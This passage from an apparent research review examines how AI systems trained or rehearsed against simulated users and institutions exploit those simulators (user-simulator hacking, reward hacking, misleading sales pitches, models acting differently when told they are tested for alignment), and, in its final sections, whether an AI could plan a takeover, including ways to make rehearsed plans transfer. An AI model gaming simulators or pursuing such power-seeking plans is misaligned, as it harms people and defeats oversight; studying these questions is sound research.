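Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants. On each of at least five turns, participants saw both replies side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. The assistant trained on the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained on the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained on the role-playing simulator.

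Suh and colleagues compared more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which language models mark each assistant's next reply against a checklist. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one:

| Simulator used in training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | – |
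| Role-play with varied personas | 61.3% | – |
| The same, with a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% | – |
| Fitted, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | – |
| Fitted, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fitted, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | – |

A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, while the largest fitted model clearly beat the smaller ones. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but not more like a user. A larger fitted model predicts users' actual messages better. WildBench probably favours the fitted simulators somewhat, because its conversations also come from WildChat. The people in the study, who had no such connection to the training data, preferred the assistant trained on the fitted simulator by a smaller margin. These participants did not try the assistants trained with personas or larger models, so the evidence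 on those comes only from automatic marking.

The fitted simulator's advantage on WildBench was largest in creative writing. It disappeared in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

### Poor fit or exploitation?

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. Training with the role-playing simulator raised the graders' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the assistant was tested with that simulator, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fitted simulator, and people saw no improvement. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator reached 82.5 with that simulator and 82.8 with a second one, fitted to later conversations.

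That assistant also scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator, which it had never encountered. The role-playing simulator therefore gave nearly equal scores to two assistants that people could tell apart. This looks more like poor fit than exploitation, because the better assistant scored about as well with that simulator as the assistant trained on it. People also liked the assistant trained on role-play about as much as the untrained one, whereas exploitation would tend to make it worse.

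Suh and colleagues go further and suggest that training had optimised for a narrow range of behaviour specific to the simulator. Showing this would require testing the assistant with people at several points in training, to see whether an early improvement later disappeared.

A fitted simulator can still be exploited. It learned from conversations with older chatbots, so as the assistant changes, it may lead the simulator into exchanges unlike any in its data. Suh and colleagues propose retraining the simulator on new conversations, or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, as MBPO does with its short rollouts.

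Training a simulator on people in one setting may not make it more realistic in another. UserLM, an earlier simulator trained on WildChat users, scored 62.0 for similarity to people in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, below the best prompted models. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. WildChat contains open-ended chats, while a τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions about what to request. Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason.

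### Games with human partners

Training against a fitted model of people has a precedent in games. Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Suh and colleagues recount that agents that learn together can settle on conventions that fail with human partners. Carroll and colleagues instead trained an agent with a model that imitated human play, and the agent could coordinate with real people.

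Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage and collide unless both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of an agent can settle on the left and never collide. If people keep right 80% of the time, that agent will collide with them in 80% of meetings. An agent trained with an accurate model of people would keep right and collide in only 20%. The copy plays well, but it is a poor prediction of what a person will do. Training the two copies together makes the prediction worse, because they adjust to each other instead of to people.

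Conventions matter less in a two-player contest such as chess, where a strong enough strategy works whatever the opponent's habits. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who need each other's support, so an agent has to anticipate what the others will accept. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) trained Diplomacy agents to win while staying close to human play, using an objective of this form:

score = expected return − λ × (distance from a model of human play)

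When λ is zero, the agent can develop any convention that works with its copies. When λ is very large, it only imitates people. At values in between, it can improve on human play without assuming its partners have stopped playing like humans. The best of these agents ranked first in a tournament with human players. The penalty for departing from human play has much the same role as MOPO's uncertainty penalty.

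### User-simulator hacking

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of exploitation, which they call user-simulator hacking. They trained a 32-billion-parameter customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customers. The reward depended on whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state, so pleasing a simulated customer wasn't enough to raise it, but the customer could still help the agent by giving hints or agreeing too readily.

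Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with the simulator's temperature at 0.1, which makes its replies highly predictable, and another at 1.0. They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1. Neither agent had trained with GPT-4.1. The low-temperature agent learned faster and earned more reward in training, and its test scores with DeepSeek stayed high. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

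Lowering a simulator's temperature can make a trick much more reliable. If a question gets a useful hint out of the simulator 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gets one 98% of the time at 0.1. This calculation treats the reply as a single choice between giving the hint and withholding it, where a temperature of T raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A trick that needs three such hints in a row works 22% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95% of the time at 0.1. Noise in the Doom experiment made tricks unreliable in much the same way.

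The curves show that the low-temperature agent came to depend on something specific to DeepSeek, but they don't show which phrases were responsible. The experiment also can't show how far the agent's success with people would have fallen, because GPT-4.1 is itself a language model. GPT-4.1 may share some of DeepSeek's habits, such as excessive politeness, and this test wouldn't reveal that an agent was exploiting a shared habit.

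Training on a simulator can even leave an assistant worse than it was at the start. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help users edit documents. The simulated user could see the finished text the assistant was supposed to reach, and they found that such simulators often accept bad edits or reveal the answer. Training with one lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training on fixed conversation histories, with no simulator, raised it to 33.8. Training with a simulator fitted to recorded conversations raised it to 34.6.

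Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to exploitation, which fits with the score falling below its starting value. On a maths-tutoring task, however, training with the same kind of unfitted simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, so the simulator's faults did not always spoil the training. The conversations used for fitting came from a larger language model, so this is another test of transfer between simulators.

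The simulation lemma, which limits how far simulated returns can be from real ones, has a version for conversations. If the error is the same at every turn, the largest possible gap is about 3.7 times as large for ten turns as for five.

Transfer between simulators sometimes works. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuasion policy trained on one simulated listener also worked on language models it had not encountered. The policy earns reward for changing the listener's beliefs, which are estimated from the listener model's internal probabilities instead of its replies. That may make it harder for the policy to earn reward from superficial agreement, though a real listener could still resist arguments that sway every model.

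### More varied customers, tested on people

Raising the temperature is a crude way to vary simulated users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an evolutionary search to write instructions for simulated customers, keeping the instructions that made conversations resemble recorded human ones. The resulting customers might withhold an order number at first or answer only one question at a time. Human judges thought they were human 80.4% of the time, about the same rate as for real customers.

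The researchers trained one agent on successful conversations with the ordinary simulator and another on a mixture that included conversations with the new customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. The second took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first. If the chats were split about evenly, the difference in task success could be due to chance. Because the agents learned by imitating successful conversations, they had less opportunity to exploit a simulator than agents that learn by trial and error. The result is therefore better evidence that simulating people more accurately helps than that varying the simulated people prevents exploitation.

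### Sales pitches that carried over

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a language model to write sales pitches that appealed to simulated customers, then tested its pitches on real people. The model wrote pairs of pitches for electronics, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different biographies who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches and the simulated customers' stated reasons. On new products, simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's about 55.9% of the time, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

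Almost the whole gain carried over, which makes this the best result here for the view that exploitation can be contained. But the optimisation was mild. The model went through the training examples only once and gained just six percentage points in simulation, so it had little chance to find rare weaknesses in the simulated customers. The participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't spend any money. El and Zou also trained models to write campaign messages and social media posts, with simulated gains of up to 7.5 points, but tested only the sales pitches on people.

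A message that persuades real people can still be dishonest. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Using false claims that persuade both simulated and real customers is reward hacking, not model exploitation, because the simulator correctly predicts the claims' effect.

### Accurate averages and good choices

A simulator can predict the average response well and still be a bad basis for choosing what to do for each person. *DiPS* (2026) compared three methods of persuading residents to evacuate, first on simulated residents and then on people playing the same characters. Overall acceptance was similar in the two tests, but the best method differed between them for several characters. A planner that used the simulation to choose a method for each resident would have chosen the wrong one for some of them.

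*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) found that simulated participants shifted towards environmentally friendly behaviour much more than real people did after the same kind of persuasion. If a simulation exaggerates the effects of all messages uniformly, it still ranks the messages correctly. According to a review cited in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), simulations often predict the direction of an effect correctly but predict its size much less reliably.

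The size of the effect matters when an offer costs something. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a week at £100 each. Each item costs the shop £60, so its weekly profit is £4,000. With a 10% discount, simulated customers buy 150 items, which would raise the profit to £4,500. Real customers buy 120, and the profit falls to £3,600. The simulation correctly predicted that the discount would increase sales, but the shop loses £400 a week by acting on it. An optimiser free to set the discount would tend to make the loss worse, because it would choose a discount to suit the exaggerated response.

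Adding detail to the simulated people doesn't necessarily improve the ranking either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) used past headline experiments by the website Upworthy to compare a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader, and found that the panel ranked the headlines worse.

Persuasion is also hard to simulate because its success depends on the listener's initial views. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce participants' initial views. Some models predicted the later changes reasonably well, but only when given those views. In a rehearsal with several rounds, each later round starts from opinions the simulator produced, so supplying real ones at the start doesn't keep the later rounds accurate.

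Simulated people can still be useful for deciding what to test. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that simulated users are likely to exaggerate results, partly because they revise texts more diligently than people do. The researchers still used the simulation to compare algorithms and prepare their experiment with people. Using a simulator this way is safer than running a search to completion inside it, because real people then choose from a short list and can reject a candidate that only simulated users like.

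Such a list may omit strategies that would have worked. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of its human targets, and human persuaders succeeded 45% of the time. Both did far better than they would have against a program that responded rationally to the same information. People seemed to tolerate, and perhaps even be swayed by, a lot of information that wasn't tailored to what they needed to know. A search against the rational program would have discarded that approach before trying it on people.

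## How well simulated institutions match real ones

A legislature or regulator is harder to simulate than a customer because its behaviour depends on written rules and procedures as well as on the people in it. Some researchers have language models play the officials or organisations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models played national decision-makers. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five models showed some early escalation, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

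Some simulations of institutions have models play the officials. Others give a model the institution's written rules and a proposed plan, and the model works out which actions the plan involves and what gains or losses they would bring. Role-play fails if the models don't behave as officials would. A model that applies the rules can read every one correctly and still miss how real officials reinterpret or rewrite them.

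### The validation problem

Roboticists can run the same plan on a robot many times, but nobody can put the same bill to the same legislature twice under the same conditions. Researchers who simulate institutions therefore often check only whether the simulation looks plausible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated societies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. This is a weak test for language models because they can write a convincing committee debate even when a real committee would behave differently.

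A few simulations allow better checks. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team to simulate a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 agents. The team came to trust the simulation by starting with scenarios it could compare with reality. It then used the results in volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, but not as forecasts. The team can compare the simulated crowd with a real one at each year's graduation, but it can't make that comparison for a shooting, where a crowd model that works on an ordinary day may fail.

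### Checking predictions against the policy record

GPS-Bench, a benchmark by Le and colleagues, tests simulations on measures whose results are on record. It contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments about AI, and people annotated 679 cases. The test measures date from 2024 or later, and any training examples are older. A model must predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 types of stakeholder it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one.

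To score predictions of whether a measure will pass, Le and colleagues average the accuracy on adopted measures with the accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.5. A model given the bill scored 0.80, and adding the events that led up to the bill raised this to 0.89. But a rule based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86. Jurisdiction is informative because passage rates differ widely between jurisdictions. In six US Congresses, for example, only 14 of 558 AI-related bills became law. On 329 US bills, models given only the title scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Le and colleagues withheld the summaries in that test because most revealed the outcome.

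The models' training data may also have included the real outcomes. The main model, a version of GPT-3.5 with training data up to September 2021, still correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. To rule out memorization, Le and colleagues have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures, which they will score after Congress adjourns in January 2027.

The other two tasks compare a single model that considers all the stakeholders together with separate agents that each represent one. The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the correct answers without adding many wrong ones:

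| Method, without training | Who is affected | Help or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | about 0.25 | 0.39 |
| One model considers everyone | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Separate agents | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Separate agents, one exchange of views | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, three rounds of messages | – | 0.70 |

The baseline for the first task marks every stakeholder as affected, and the baseline for the second always gives the more common answer. Separate agents barely beat the first baseline, because an agent asked only about itself tends to answer that it is affected. They also lack context about other groups, which matters because a rule that restricts one group often benefits another.

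Fine-tuning on the historical record gave the best predictions of whether a measure would help or harm a stakeholder. On 1,331 measure-stakeholder pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on earlier measures scored 0.85, compared with 0.56 and 0.67 for two much larger models without this fine-tuning. A language model wrote some of the labels used in both training and testing, so part of this gain may come from learning that model's labelling patterns. On pairs labelled only by people, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.72. Le and colleagues conclude that splitting the task among interacting agents does not outperform fine-tuning, though the two approaches were scored on different cases.

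The models were weakest at predicting what each actor would do next, which is the prediction a planner needs most. Le and colleagues had two models predict which of 15 types of public action, such as lobbying or suing, an actor would take, if any. The models scored 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.12 for predicting that everyone always complies. Their scores rose to 0.25 and 0.18 when they were also given the actor's past behaviour.

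Conversation between agents added little. In a simulation of the 2022 US export controls on advanced chips, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments, and no agent changed its position. In a version with 13 agents, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When Le and colleagues told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A planner testing such an alliance in this simulation could find it impossible or fairly easy, depending on whether the agents were given that instruction.

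### Wargames with human players

Wargames provide another comparison, because people and models can play the same scenario. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in 80 games.

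GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams the test could miss a sizeable difference.

The simulated teams also lacked much of what makes real teams hard to predict. Their members rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A planner couldn't use such a simulation to learn how best to approach a hawkish committee, because the hawks and the doves would react alike. The simulated teams were also more likely to follow a restrained first move with an aggressive second one. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time and GPT-4o 86%,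 compared with 65% for human teams.

Newer models don't clearly do better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models the same briefings and choices as student teams in four political simulations. The models picked the students' option 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match 17% to 33% of the time.

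Part of the drop in agreement may reflect a change in the scenarios, because the wildfire scenario, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The study also had roughly one human decision for each choice, so it can't show how often two student teams would have agreed. Its participants were students, who may decide differently from officials. Even so, the second round matters most to a planner, which has to predict how others will respond once events are under way.

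Without human players, it is hard to tell whether odd behaviour is a flaw in the simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, although the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. A player who rehearsed a strategy against GPT-5.2 without a deadline would therefore be prepared for a much more passive opponent than they would meet with one. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

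### Simulated leaders and the wording of a prompt

Simulated officials can also change their decisions when nothing relevant has changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 expert-written scenarios, and asked each question five times with the answers in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human players for comparison, so these figures measure consistency, not realism.

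Random variation gives a planner little to exploit, as with the noise in the Doom experiment. A repeatable response to irrelevant wording is more dangerous. For example, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, each playing a national leader, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, with every model giving a lower rating.

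The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence. When it was included, that number fell to 8, and civilian casualties had the largest effect on the other 12. Chupilkin placed the sentence at the start of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work inside another country's diplomatic message. But a planner that writes its own messages could try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones that pacify the simulated leader, even though a real leader would have no reason to respond to most of them.

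### Searching written rules for loopholes

The studies discussed so far measure how well simulations match reality, but none runs a long search inside a simulation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran such searches in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real regulations, in areas such as finance and healthcare, that people had found ways around and authorities later tightened. For these, they restored the older, weaker rules and checked whether a model would find the loopholes people had found.

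The training works as follows:

1. A 30-billion-parameter model, the policy, reads the rules, its role and the scoring criteria. The instructions ask for a high score and don't mention loopholes.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary language.
3. The simulator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, applies written rules about their effects and computes a score. The policy never sees the list or those rules.
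4. A learning algorithm makes the better plans more likely.
5. Each successful loophole becomes a new restriction, which later plans must respect.
6. The cycle runs ten times, for a total of 60 plans.

The reward for a valid plan is:

reward = η + q

Here η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group, from 0 to 1. The best plan in a group therefore gets a reward of 2 if it sets a record and 1.5 otherwise. A plan that breaks one of the added restrictions gets a reward of 0. The policy therefore keeps searching for new ways to score after the restrictions block the old ones.

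Liu and colleagues compared this method with three others that also produced 60 plans but did not train the model. Recall is the share of known fixes that at least one plan would have made necessary. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that match a known fix. The last two columns cover invented rules with planted loopholes and the same rules rewritten for fictional worlds such as a magical academy.

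| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| All 60 plans in one pass | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing restrictions | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

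These results are the best evidence so far that searching a simulated institution can reveal weaknesses in the real one. A loophole is a flaw in the rules, so a faithful copy of the rules contains it too. A planner that finds a loophole is hacking the institution's rewards and may not be exploiting a simulator error.

Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery of a loophole but hardly changed recall. Liu and colleagues also continued training on five regulations for 100 cycles instead of ten. The highest scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating, and later plans often reworded an old trick to comply with the new restrictions.

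### How much the loophole results prove

Reinforcement learning found 7.5 percentage points more of the known fixes than one-pass sampling, which is less than one extra fix for a regulation with ten. The policy's first successful strategy already matched 44% of the fixes on average, so most of what it found did not need a long search. Some of these matches come from very broad plans, including one that combined so many tactics that it matched nine of the ten fixes to its regulation.

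Memorized training data could explain some of the success, because news reports, court decisions and policy documents describe the real loopholes. In a simulation of pharmaceutical patent rules, the policy's discoveries first matched a 2003 law, then a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and then reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. The last match could reflect real foresight, or the training data may have described the proposed reforms.

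The fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, are a better test because no news reports describe their loopholes. One-pass sampling found 60.60% of the planted loopholes, so a model can find weaknesses by reading unfamiliar rules. Reinforcement learning did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each rule system centring on a single planted loophole, which leaves little for further search to find. Another possibility is that, on real regulations, training mainly helps the model recall more of what it has read.

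There is some evidence that training teaches a more general skill. The best version of the policy trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained directly on the invented rules or the fictional worlds. However, picking the best of several versions tilts the comparison in that policy's favour.

SocioHack's designers also started from regulations with documented loopholes and wrote the simulator's actions and their effects so that exploiting those loopholes would be rewarded. Someone who didn't know where the loopholes were might leave out the actions needed to exploit them. SocioHack therefore shows that a search can find loopholes that a simulator represents, but not that an ordinary simulator would represent unknown ones. About 13% of the distinct strategies for the real regulations matched no known fix, but no legal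 experts checked whether they would have worked.

Gemini served as both the simulator and the judge of whether a plan matched a fix, so Liu and colleagues compared it with people in both roles. As a judge, it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plan and fix, while two annotators working separately had agreed on only 83. As a simulator, it listed the actions in each plan, and annotators accepted its list in 90% of their judgements. For plans where it had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the list only 74% of the time. Neither check covers the effects that Gemini assigned to those actions.

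### Was the policy gaming the simulator?

A policy could also score well by learning Gemini's quirks. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans, each in both orders, and asked which plan would score higher. One plan in each pair had scored points and the other hadn't. The model was right 53.7% of the time and mostly picked whichever plan came first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy was not simply exploiting the simulator's quirks, because it could not reliably predict which plan would score higher.

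This is weak evidence, because a system can exploit a simulator without being able to predict it. The Doom agent learned to make fireballs vanish, though it could not answer questions about them. The result can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the successful plans scored well by exploiting weaknesses in the rules, a model that understood those weaknesses should have recognised the better plan more often.

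The matches with real fixes are better evidence. Regulators, courts and legislators made those changes independently of Gemini, and the policy never saw them during training. A policy that only exploited Gemini's misreadings would have been unlikely to find the weaknesses they fixed. A more direct test would score the finished plans with a simulator built on a different model, much as Zeng and colleagues did with their customer-service agents, and have lawyers examine the plans that did well in both simulators.

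Liu and colleagues tried none of their plans on a live institution, so their results don't show what a plan would achieve against one. In a simulation of social media rules, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting, but those points come from a scoring sheet and don't measure real gains. A regulator's later fix shows that the regulator thought a loophole worth closing, but not how much a particular plan would have earned or how long it would have worked before someone noticed. Liu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage.

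## How badly a strategy rehearsed on simulated institutions would transfer

Whether a strategy rehearsed on simulated institutions would work on real ones matters most in the debate over AI takeover, which concerns whether an AI system could gain power by planning better than the people around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it could, compare such a system to the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a human opponent can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict who will win. A review of the book in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled three questions, including whether such an AI would succeed.

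Unlike the chess engine Stockfish, which has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, a planner facing a government has only an approximate model of how officials will respond.

### The argument over long-range planning

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that planning skill brings less advantage as the horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model easily beats historical averages over the next few days, but its advantage shrinks until it does no better than the averages. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business strategy and politics, because outcomes there depend on many people over many years. An AI that planned decades ahead would then have little advantage over humans who used AI for shorter tasks such as engineering.

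Barak and Edelman support this with the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored 7.4 on average, while those who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 6.7 but earned three times as much. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the research group AI Impacts replies that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful traits, such as charisma, would produce the same figures. It concludes that Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap between human and AI planners, but not one close to zero. The tests also cover only human levels of ability, so they are weak evidence about a planner far above that range.

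*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from unpredictability would apply equally to humans, who do manage to plan. Defending such an argument would require showing that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Barak and Edelman's essay argued instead that an AI with no advantage at long range would choose short plans in areas where it had one, such as breaking into computer networks. In the same discussion, Edelman argued that coordination and deterrence could still stop a hostile AI, as long as it wasn't much more capable than its human-run adversaries. If the commenter is right, the dispute is more about how reliably a fairly short series of moves would work than about forecasting decades ahead.

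In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the prediction is already failing for both tasks. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models trailed the best human forecasters by about 20% and would catch up by mid-2027 if the trend continued. Matching those forecasters would not refute the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people, but a further year or two of the same trend would.

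### Why transfer could be poor

Rare crises leave few examples to learn from. Li and colleagues, who built the simulated graduation ceremony, note that emergency planners can't run field experiments, for practical and ethical reasons, and that observations from one emergency are hard to apply to another. If a government has been through ten comparable crises without calling in the army, the chance that it will do so in the next one could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

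Barak and Edelman add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about six attempts in a thousand get through 100 steps, so a learner that is rewarded only at the end has almost nothing to learn from and must rely on a simulator.

Better measurement may extend a forecast only slightly. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about four collisions. AI Impacts applies this to a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends in disaster for humanity. No planner, however intelligent, could rely on such a chain, because some link would depend on something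 unpredictable.

People also react when someone plans against them. A regulator who notices a company relying on a loophole may close it, whereas a warehouse floor doesn't become more slippery because a cart relies on it. Even people who aren't opponents change their behaviour once a policy is in force, which is the basis of the Lucas critique in economics. Officials also bluff and conceal how far they would go, so the public record that language models train on can be misleading about the facts a strategist needs.

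Search makes these problems worse because it favours plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose a simulator misplaces up to 5% of the probability at each step, and the planner tolerates errors worth one step's maximum reward. The guarantee in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* would then cover only about five steps.

### Why transfer could be good enough

A strategist can choose which predictions to depend on. AI Impacts argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some forecasts are impossible at any level of intelligence, because uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects visible events. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replied that a good planner would look for plans that don't need those forecasts. For example, bribing a guard doesn't require predicting everything else the guard will do.

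A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the better a planner can influence outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stays upright if its base vibrates fast enough. AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that this would take daily adjustments as new uncertainty builds up. A planner that could frequently observe and act on an institution might be able to steer it in the same way.

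The planner can also rehearse against many different simulators and keep only the plans that work in most of them, as roboticists do when they randomise friction and mass. Before relying on part of a plan, it can test that part on real people, for example by sending two versions of a letter to a few hundred recipients.

How much of a strategy a company can test while carrying it out depends on the type of plan. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser, which explains how each decision would improve something measurable, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy pays off only if the company follows it to the end. Selling a product at a loss to gain market share is a plan the adviser could explain, and managers can check the market share after a month. A plan that resembles a deep queen sacrifice in chess gives no such interim result, so an error in the simulator could go unnoticed until the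 end.

### A rough calculation

If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going as simulated, the whole plan has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of going as simulated. For a five-step plan, the chance is 77%. These figures are for a planner that can't adapt, since one that can might still reach its goal after a step goes differently than simulated.

The figure of 0.95 is too high if it comes from moves chosen at random, because the planner chooses only moves that the simulator says will work. Suppose the simulator judges 95% of moves correctly, whether they would work or not, and repeats the same mistakes if the planner runs it again. Out of 1,000 possible moves, 100 would really work. The simulator approves 95 of these, but it also approves 45 of the 900 that would fail. Only 95 of the 140 approved moves work, or 68%. The rarer a working move is, the worse this gets:

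| Share of possible moves that would really work | Share of approved moves that work | Chance that all 20 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 36% |
| 20% | 83% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.04% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. A planner that keeps to familiar moves, most of which work, would be near the top of the table. One that tries to overthrow a government would probably be near the bottom, because most possible ways of doing so would fail.

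Checking each move in several simulators helps a lot if their errors are independent. In the bottom row, requiring every move to pass a check in three simulators would raise the chance that the whole plan works from 0.04% to 97%. But if all three simulators share half of their errors, the chance rises only to about 1%, because the shared errors pass every check.

A single simulator error can also affect every step of a plan. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator is wrong about who really makes the decisions in a ministry. If it is wrong, each step works half the time, and if it is right, every step works. Each step still works 95% of the time on average, but a 20-step plan works about 90% of the time, instead of the 36% expected if steps failed independently. When the plan does fail, though, many of its steps fail, and a new plan from the same simulator will rest on the same error.

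Replanning can rescue a plan if the planner notices a failed step and finds another way to achieve the same result. If it repairs a share r of failures, a step with probability p of working becomes one with probability p + (1 − p) × r:

| Chance that a step works at first | No repairs | Half of failures repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 68% | 0.04% | 3% | 26% |

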